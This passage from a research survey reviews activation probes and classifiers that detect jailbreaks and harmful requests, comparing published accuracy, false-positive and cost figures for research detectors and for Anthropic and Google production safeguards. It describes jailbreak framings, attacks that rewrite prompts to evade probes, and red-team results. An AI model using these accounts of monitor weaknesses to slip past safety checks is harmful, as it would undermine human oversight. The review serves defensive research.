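|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat and WildJailbreak, monotonicity | 94.1% | 94.1% | 75.9% |
| UltraChat and WildJailbreak, Kendall's τ | 79.8% | 75.2% | 79.6% |
| JailbreakBench harmless prompts, monotonicity | 34.8% | 34.7% | 43.6% |

The last row uses harmless prompts on sensitive themes, such as how to dispose of hazardous medical waste. The paper attributes the sharp drop to overlap between the two kinds of prompt. But complete overlap would give 50%, and these results are lower, so the detector usually scored the harmless prompts as more harmful than the harmful ones. Against StrongREJECT, the detector ranked the pair correctly only 9% of the time on Llama. Some of the "harmless" labels are debatable, though. One of these prompts asks for an email that gets a user to enter login details.

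The layer-by-layer results suggest that the wording or length of the prompts may explain much of the original success. On Llama, the highest entropy anywhere in the prompt separated the two groups 93.0% of the time when measured at the first layer, where the model has done little processing. Length could matter because a longer prompt has more chances to contain one very uncertain prediction. The paper leaves comparisons with length, wording and topic to future work.

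The method also needs some labelled examples, because the trend for harmful prompts is downward in Llama and Qwen but upward in Gemma. The Llama and Gemma versions were base models, so here too the signal appears without safety training that could cause a conflict.

### Separating the aim of a request from its framing

Many jailbreaks keep a harmful aim and change only its presentation, for instance by asking for a film scene in which a character explains how to cheat in an online exam. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues built a detector for the presentation alone in *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026).

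They first had GPT-4.1 rewrite prompts, changing either the aim or the framing while keeping the other fixed. With the plain requests added, this produced 6,269 prompts, both harmful and harmless. They then trained a small network on a model's activations, with one output for aim and one for framing. Training makes the aim outputs similar for prompts that share an aim, and the framing outputs similar for prompts that share a framing. It also discourages overlap between the two outputs and requires that together they can reconstruct the original activation.

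The detector, FrameShield, compares a prompt's framing output *v* with those of about 1,200 harmless prompts:

$$z = W(v - \mu), \qquad s = \lVert z - PP^{\top} z \rVert^2$$

Here *μ* is the average over harmless prompts, and *W* (a different matrix from the one above) rescales the output so that harmless prompts vary equally in every direction. *P* selects the directions that account for 80% of the original variation, and the score is the squared length of the part of *z* outside those directions. If *z* is (3, 1, 2) and *P* selects only the first direction, the score is 1² + 2², or 5. FrameShield flags a prompt if its score exceeds the 95th percentile for harmless prompts.

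The separation between framing and aim is only partial. On Llama 3 8B, differences in framing explained 22% of the variation in the framing output, and differences in aim explained 18%. The researchers consider some overlap necessary, since not every aim fits every framing. This overlap means FrameShield may be reacting partly to harmful content.

The table compares the accuracy of two versions of FrameShield with that of JBShield, an earlier detector that looks for harmful content and jailbreak patterns in activations. One version reads the last layer, and the other reads whichever of the later layers best separated 125 harmful prompts from 125 harmless ones. The "new aims" columns show accuracy on categories of aim, such as fraud, that the researchers left out of the harmless reference set.

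| Model | JBShield | Last layer | Last layer, new aims | Chosen layer | Chosen layer, new aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 82% | 72% | 76% | 83% |
| Llama 2 7B | 73% | 58% | 69% | 80% | 72% |
| Vicuna 7B | 60% | 67% | 72% | 81% | 73% |
| Vicuna 13B | 63% | 76% | 79% | 81% | 59% |
| Mistral 7B | 71% | 79% | 67% | 76% | 83% |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 59% | 66% | 74% | 74% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66% | 79% | 72% | 94% | 65% |
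| Qwen3 4B | 70% | 76% | 73% | 89% | 75% |

The paper doesn't report false positive rates, but they can be estimated from accuracy and F1 if half of the test prompts were harmful. On that assumption, the last-layer version would have caught about 68% of harmful prompts on Llama 3 and wrongly flagged about 4% of harmless ones, close to the 5% that the threshold is meant to allow. On Llama 2, it would have caught about 98% of harmful prompts but wrongly flagged about 82% of harmless ones.

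Farzam and colleagues conclude that FrameShield generalises well to new aims. The drop from 94% to 65% on Qwen2.5 is a clear exception, and the other comparisons are hard to interpret because the proportion of harmful prompts changed between tests. The published scores imply that it was at least 60% in one new-aim test and at most 40% in another.

A similar problem affects the comparison with other detectors on the original jailbreaks. For Llama 3, the paper lists 96% accuracy for FrameShield and 60% for LlamaGuard, a separate safety classifier. LlamaGuard's accuracy and F1 are consistent with a test set of only harmful prompts, whereas FrameShield's imply a set that was about four fifths harmless or more. A detector that never flagged anything would get at least about 80% accuracy on FrameShield's set and 0% on LlamaGuard's.

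The harmful prompts all derive from one collection of jailbreaks, produced by a program that keeps rephrasing a request until it works. The researchers held out categories of goals but no type of attack, so the tests included no unfamiliar kind of attack.

### Unfamiliar attacks and innocent look-alikes

*False Sense of Security*, the 2025 study by Wang, Wei and colleagues described in the first section, shows why testing probes on familiar prompts can be misleading. Its probes did far worse on unfamiliar collections of harmful prompts and flagged many harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, so they had apparently learned typical instruction patterns and trigger words rather than harmfulness.

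None of the three detectors from 2026 has passed an equivalent set of tests. Kadali and Papalexakis did not test theirs on unfamiliar types of attack or on harmless prompts that resemble attacks. The entropy score failed on sensitive but harmless prompts. Farzam's group had suitable look-alikes, such as a request for a film scene about protecting creative work from piracy, but did not report how often FrameShield flagged them.

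Most requests are routine, but the entropy score's poor result on harmless sensitive ones can still matter in practice, because jailbreaks are rare too. Suppose 100,000 prompts include 50 jailbreaks and 1,000 harmless questions on sensitive themes. A detector that catches 90% of the jailbreaks and flags half of the sensitive questions raises 500 false alarms for 45 real catches, even if it never flags a routine request. The false alarms would often affect people with a good reason to ask, such as nurses or security staff.

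Kadali and Papalexakis reply that their method can cover more attacks if the training data includes them. This is plausible, and broader training data would also answer part of the criticism in *False Sense of Security*, since a probe that relies on trigger words may have been trained on too few harmless examples containing them. The experiments by Zhao's group, in which a harmfulness direction changed a model's judgement, suggest that activations carry information beyond wording. However, training a detector on known attacks doesn't show that it will catch new ones.

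Among research detectors that read hidden states, the probe from Any-Depth Alignment comes closest to telling harmful requests from harmless ones with similar wording. It rarely flagged harmless prompts that contained alarming words, but this result doesn't cover harmless requests that copy the full wording pattern of a harmful one.

Attackers can also rewrite prompts to evade a detector. The probe that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested blocked none of the harmful prompts rewritten this way. None of the three 2026 studies includes an attacker who knows about the detector.

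### Neurons chosen without labelled examples

Trained classifiers may learn the quirks of their training data. An alternative is to use parts of the model that already respond to harmful content. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) identified about 5% of neurons as "safety neurons". Changing only their activations restored over 90% of safety performance, and the researchers also used these neurons to detect unsafe outputs before the model generated them. But the safety neurons overlapped heavily with those important for helpfulness, and the two required different activation patterns, so a detector can't just check whether a safety neuron is active.

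In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap tested neurons as detectors without training on labelled examples. They worked in the Anthropic Fellows Program and used open-weight models. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions, and an estimate of what each vector contributes to the output.

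On the kinds of text tested, the chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Avoiding labels may still be worthwhile where labelled attacks are scarce, but whether it improves detection of unfamiliar attacks would need a separate test.

The companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), reports that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This addresses the common objection that a single neuron responds to many unrelated things. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, adds the name "John" whether the prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or the writer of John's Gospel. Its contribution is easy to interpret, but it would be useless for telling a hacking question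 from a religious one.

Learned features, which researchers extract from activations with a separate tool, involve a similar trade-off. In a 2024 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers found that these features had advantages in a few situations for classifiers that detect bioweapons content. However, the features added considerable complexity, and raw activations were a strong baseline.

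### Which detectors measure conflict?

A conflict detector should respond to coercion whether the content is harmful or harmless. The table shows which kinds of prompts each 2026 study included and what its score most likely measures.

| Detector | Plain harmful requests | Harmful requests in jailbreaks | Coerced harmless text | Most likely measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns across layers | No | Yes | No | Jailbreak style |
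| Entropy trend | Yes | No | No | Wording, topic or length |
| FrameShield | Yes | Yes | No | Unusual framing and some content |

None of these scores has been shown to measure conflict. HiddenDetect comes closer to measuring the model's own response because it detects a tendency to refuse, but it can't distinguish a model that is about to refuse from one that will comply despite that tendency. The neurons that Shone and Dunlap tested detect harmful text, so they are content classifiers.

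A detector that reads only the prompt gives the same score whether or not someone prefills the answer, because later tokens can't change earlier activations. It would miss a prefill that praises blockbuster games when the model prefers indie ones. It also can't compare the model's plan with its answer, because the answer doesn't exist yet.

FrameShield's data could support a better test. Researchers could take the same harmful aim in several framings and check whether the score is higher for the framings that the model answers than for those it refuses. They would then need to repeat the comparison with harmless requests that the model normally declines. If the score followed the framing whether or not the model complied, it would be measuring style.

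## Activation probes in commercial systems

Research detectors often fail on unfamiliar prompts, but companies have still found a use for probes. In January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both published accounts of probes they had built for live traffic. Both companies' probes worked best when a slower, stronger classifier checked the doubtful cases.

### Why a probe is cheap

Anthropic's earlier safeguard, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used two separate classifiers. One checked the user's prompt, and the other checked the answer as the main model wrote it. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but it required 23.7% more computation and raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

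A probe needs little extra computation because it uses activations the main model has already calculated. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) cites an estimate, from 2025 research on detecting high-stakes conversations, that a probe needs about a millionth of the computation of a separate language model.

Anthropic tested the idea in 2025. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. A probe that averaged activations over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest language model they tried, and it had particular trouble with long prompts, where the dangerous part may be only a few words. They got better results by giving each token a score *s* and keeping a running average:

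$$\mathrm{EMA}_t = 0.5\, s_t + 0.5\, \mathrm{EMA}_{t-1}$$

The prompt's final score is the highest value this average reaches. The probe's performance fell between that of two separate classifiers that used about 2% and 9% as much compute as the main model.

The researchers also used probes as a first stage that passes only suspicious prompts to a classifier that needs more compute. If the stages use $C_1$ and $C_2$ units of compute per prompt, and a fraction *f* of harmless prompts goes on to the second, the average compute per prompt is $C_1 + f C_2$. For example, if the probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the main model, the second classifier uses as much as the main model, and 5% of prompts go on, the total is 5.1% of the main model's compute. The formula ignores harmful prompts, which the researchers assumed make up a negligible share of real traffic. In their tests, using two stages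 cut compute more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy, though nobody had attacked the probes directly.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built a full safeguard around a probe, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The earlier system checked prompts and answers separately, so an answer in coded language could look harmless on its own. They first replaced it with an *exchange classifier*, which checks the answer together with the prompt as the model writes. This was more robust but took 50% more compute, so they looked for ways to use it less often.

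At each token, the linear probe concatenates the activations from every layer and computes a single score from them. A positive score means the probe rates the exchange as more likely harmful than not. In tests on recorded jailbreaks, a probe on all layers missed about 1.4% of attacks, and probes on fewer layers missed more.

A single unusual token can produce a high score, so during training the researchers average the scores of the latest 16 tokens. If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −2, the average is −1.4 and the passage still counts as harmless. In use, the software keeps a running average instead, which takes only one stored number.

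Training presents another difficulty. Each exchange has a single label, but a harmful exchange may begin innocently. If a harmful and a harmless exchange share the same opening, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that opening. The researchers therefore weight the error at each position by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{\bar z_k/\tau}}$$

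where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score and τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. If three positions score −3, −1 and 2, their weights are 0.6%, 4.7% and 94.6%. In a harmful exchange, an innocent opening with a low score then adds almost nothing to the error. In a harmless exchange, the penalty falls mainly on the most alarming position. This suits a system in which one flag is enough to stop the answer.

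The researchers compared the probe with two separate classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from *red-teamers*, people who attack a system to test it. They set every threshold to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats. The probe stopped more attacks than the smaller classifier and almost as many as the larger one, which was trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged more benign scientific requests. The two classifiers' scores also agreed more with each other than the probe's scores did with the larger classifier's, which helps explain why combining the probe with a classifier worked best.

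In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier trained from Haiku 4.5, and the software combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the probe gives a score of 2 and the classifier gives −3. The combined score is −0.25, so with a threshold of zero the system would let the answer continue, even though the probe alone would have stopped it.

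### Cost, refusals and red-teaming

Anthropic tested the system on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a *shadow deployment*, in which a safeguard scores conversations without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The second stage therefore flagged roughly one in 110 of the exchanges it received. The table compares this system with the three that came before it.

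| System | Computation, relative to the first system | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

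The final system needs about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier and about 29 times less than the first system. Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the computation used for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from the 0.38% published for the original system in 2025 to 0.05%. But in the newer measurements, the first system refused only 0.073% of queries. Both intermediate systems refused fewer than the final one, so the probe's main benefit is lower cost.

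For the red-teaming, Anthropic offered up to $35,000 for an attack that worked across eight questions about weapons. In an estimated 1,736 hours, participants found one *high-risk vulnerability*, an attack that got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Nobody found a *universal jailbreak*, which would get it to answer all eight at that level of detail.

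This is encouraging, but the numbers are small. At the first system's rate, we would expect 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and chance would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic replaced four of the questions partway through the series. Experts outside the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak against the earlier cascade, in which a small classifier passed suspicious exchanges to a larger one, although participants in the programme had found none.

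### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to distinguish from legitimate security work, and even from ordinary programming. The probes use activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and check only what the user sends.

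Probes trained on short prompts were bad at detecting attacks in very long ones, such as a harmful request placed before or after whole collections of code. A linear probe that averages over tokens missed 99% of these attacks, because the many harmless tokens outweigh the few harmful ones. Suppose 100 tokens in a 100,000-token prompt belong to a harmful request and score 5, and the rest score −1. The average is −0.99, almost the same as for harmless code. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, still missed 88%.

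One solution is to train on long prompts, but this made training 22 times as expensive. The researchers instead designed probes that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. The first design, MultiMax, looks for the highest-scoring token:

$$f = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_j \,(v_h \cdot y_j)$$

Here $y_j$ is the activation at token *j* after a small network has processed it, and each of the *H* vectors $v_h$ gives a separate way of scoring it. With a single vector, the prompt in the example scores 5, however much code surrounds the request. But a long harmless prompt is more likely than a short one to contain a misleading token. One version of MultiMax missed 0.4% of long attacks but flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts.

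The design that the researchers selected reduces this problem by averaging within short windows before taking the maximum. For one set of scores $v_j$ and attention weights $\alpha_j$, it computes

$$f = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

so a single odd token has less influence, while a harmful passage of ten tokens or more can still stand out. The table compares this probe with simpler ones and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers prompted to act as a classifier.

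| Test prompts | Averaging probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Prompted Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts, wrongly flagged | 1.05% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts, wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Short harmless security questions, wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations, wrongly flagged | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
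| Short attacks, missed | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks, missed | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns, missed | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks, missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories, missed | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The new design solves the problem of length. It helps less when an attack spans several turns, and hardly at all when another model has rewritten the request as a story. Kramár and colleagues summarise performance with a weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The selected probe's error was 2.64% and Flash's was 2.04%. They write that another version of the probe beat every language model, but its published error of 2.50% is also higher than Flash's.

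The probe can reach accuracy similar to Flash's at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, so the researchers combined the two. The probe clears prompts that score very low and flags those that score very high, and Flash decides the rest. When Flash handled about 8% of prompts, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either did alone. A cheaper setting still beat Flash at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost. However, the uncertainty ranges are wide, and most of them overlap.

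Google has since deployed misuse probes in public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed that work. They report no detection or refusal rates from live traffic, so we can't compare the deployed probes with Anthropic's.

### Why false positives decide usefulness

Harmful requests are rare, so even a small false positive rate can swamp the correct flags. If a fraction *π* of exchanges is harmful, a detector catches a fraction *d* of those, and its false positive rate is *f*, then the share of its flags that are correct is

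$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 0.1% false positive rate would catch 90 of the 100 harmful exchanges in a million. It would also flag about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct. With the selected Gemini probe's rates for short prompts, 91.4% detection and 0.7% false positives, about 1.3% of flags would be correct.

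A second stage can change this considerably. Suppose the first stage uses a looser threshold that catches 99 of the 100 harmful exchanges and passes on 5% of the harmless ones, about 50,000. The second stage then flags 95% of the harmful exchanges it receives and 0.1% of the harmless ones. The system catches 94 harmful exchanges and raises 50 false alarms, so about 65% of its flags are correct. It misses fewer harmful exchanges than the single detector did.

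This only works if the second stage is accurate on the exchanges that reach it, which are likely to be harder than average because they were difficult for the first stage to classify. If the second stage flagged 2% of the harmless exchanges it received, it would again produce 1,000 false alarms, and only about 9% of its flags would be correct.

The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's flag rate of 0.05%, which amounts to 500 flags per million exchanges. If 100 of the million were harmful and the system caught them all, the other 400 flags, or 80%, would be wrong. A company may accept flagging 400 harmless exchanges in a million if the alternative is helping somebody make a weapon.

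False alarms also accumulate when a system checks one task many times. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that with a 5% false positive rate per check, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten independent checks is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A monitor can also rank inputs well but miss many cases when its threshold is set to limit false alarms. In a test on high-stakes inputs, a monitor that used both activations and visible text ranked random pairs correctly 95.7% of the time, but caught only 64.2% of the high-stakes cases with a threshold set for 5% false alarms. Another monitor, for agents that might obey instructions hidden in tool results, ranked pairs correctly 92% of the time but caught none of 38 unsafe cases at its 5% threshold.

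Setting a strict threshold also takes a lot of harmless data. By Gao's formula, an operator who wants 95% confidence that the false positive rate is at most 0.1% needs at least 2,995 independent harmless cases. Those cases must resemble the traffic the detector will monitor.

Policy also affects how many harmless requests a safeguard blocks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it preferred false positives to helping with a biological weapon. Blocked queries went to a less capable model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes an early Anthropic figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to another model. In August, after Anthropic rewrote its rules and retrained the classifier, biology-related switches fell by about 85% in its tests.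 For cybersecurity, Anthropic deliberately blocks some benign requests as a "safety margin". Both posts describe these safeguards as classifiers and do not mention activation probes.

### Access, retraining and timing

Only someone who runs the model can read its activations. A business that uses a model through another company's interface can check the text but can't add its own probe. Operators also need suitable software, and Khatri (2026) notes in *Undercurrent* that existing tools for reading activations are for offline research and don't run inside the software that handles live requests. Khatri's tool can run a probe while the model generates and stop a request before the next token. It can also run the probe separately, which avoids slowing the response, but then it can't stop the request before the next token.

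In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured how much live checking slows a model. Their probe, from the company Reflection AI, monitors an open model called Beam and updates a small memory at every token, so its score can reflect earlier messages. With 64 users at once, the probe reduced output by 4.8% when it shared the model's processors, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Running the probe on its own processor cut the loss of output to 0.6%. Delivering each score in time can slow the model even if computing the score takes almost no work.

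A probe is also specific to one model. Another model represents the same content with different activations, so the developer has to retrain the probe and reset its thresholds. A classifier that reads text is easier to reuse with a new model. Reflection AI's training set had more than a million labelled passages. Its developers could reuse those labels for another model, but they would have to run that model on every passage to get new activations.

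Performance also varies with the traffic. The researchers chose a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of benign sessions in a demanding validation set. It flagged 5.4% of benign sessions in their main test, but only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. On sessions from real use, the probe flagged 6.9% of benign cases, compared with 2.5% on synthetic sessions, and it missed more of the harmful cases.

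Some warnings come too late. Harm readings can rise only after the model has begun its answer, as Chua's group found with disguised requests. Alfano and colleagues compared the first alert with the first passage labelled as harmful, which could be part of either the request or the model's response:

| First alert | Harmful sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first harmful passage | 279 | 10% |
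| During it | 1,586 | 56% |
| After it | 795 | 28% |
| No alert | 168 | 6% |

A late alert may still prevent most of the damage in a long session, but it can't retract text the user has already seen or undo a command an agent has already run. An operator can hold back each piece of text until it has been scored, as Reflection AI did in its speed tests, though this doesn't help if the score rises only several sentences later.

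Attackers can weaken a detector by adapting to it, and Kramár and colleagues say their own methods do not significantly reduce the success of such attacks.

### Trained on harm, not on conflict

All three groups trained their probes to find harmful content. Anthropic's labels mark exchanges with content the model should refuse, Google's mark requests for help with cyberattacks, and Reflection AI's mark harmful requests and harmful assistance. None of these labels records whether the model would have written the text if asked plainly.

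In the two-by-two test, harmful answers are positive examples and harmless answers are negative examples, whether the model wrote them freely or was coerced, for example by a jailbreak. The training data for Anthropic's 2025 probes included jailbreak templates and prefilled openings, apparently in both the harmful and harmless examples. If so, training rewarded the probes for ignoring signs of coercion. A perfect probe of this kind would give the same reading for freely written and coerced text with the same content.

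The training of Anthropic's probe doesn't distinguish recognising harm from resisting it. That is an advantage for a company that wants to block instructions for weapons, which are dangerous whether or not the model resisted. But it means that the success of such probes is not evidence that conflict signals are ready for use. Anthropic's public account could give a different impression, because it compares the activations to Claude's "gut intuitions" and describes patterns that mean something like "this seems harmful".

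A conflict detector could still use the same engineering. It could read activations with little extra compute, average its scores over tokens and pass doubtful cases to a second stage. Low base rates would also limit it in the same way. If one exchange in 10,000 were coerced, a detector that caught 90% of coerced exchanges and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would be right in fewer than 1% of its flags.
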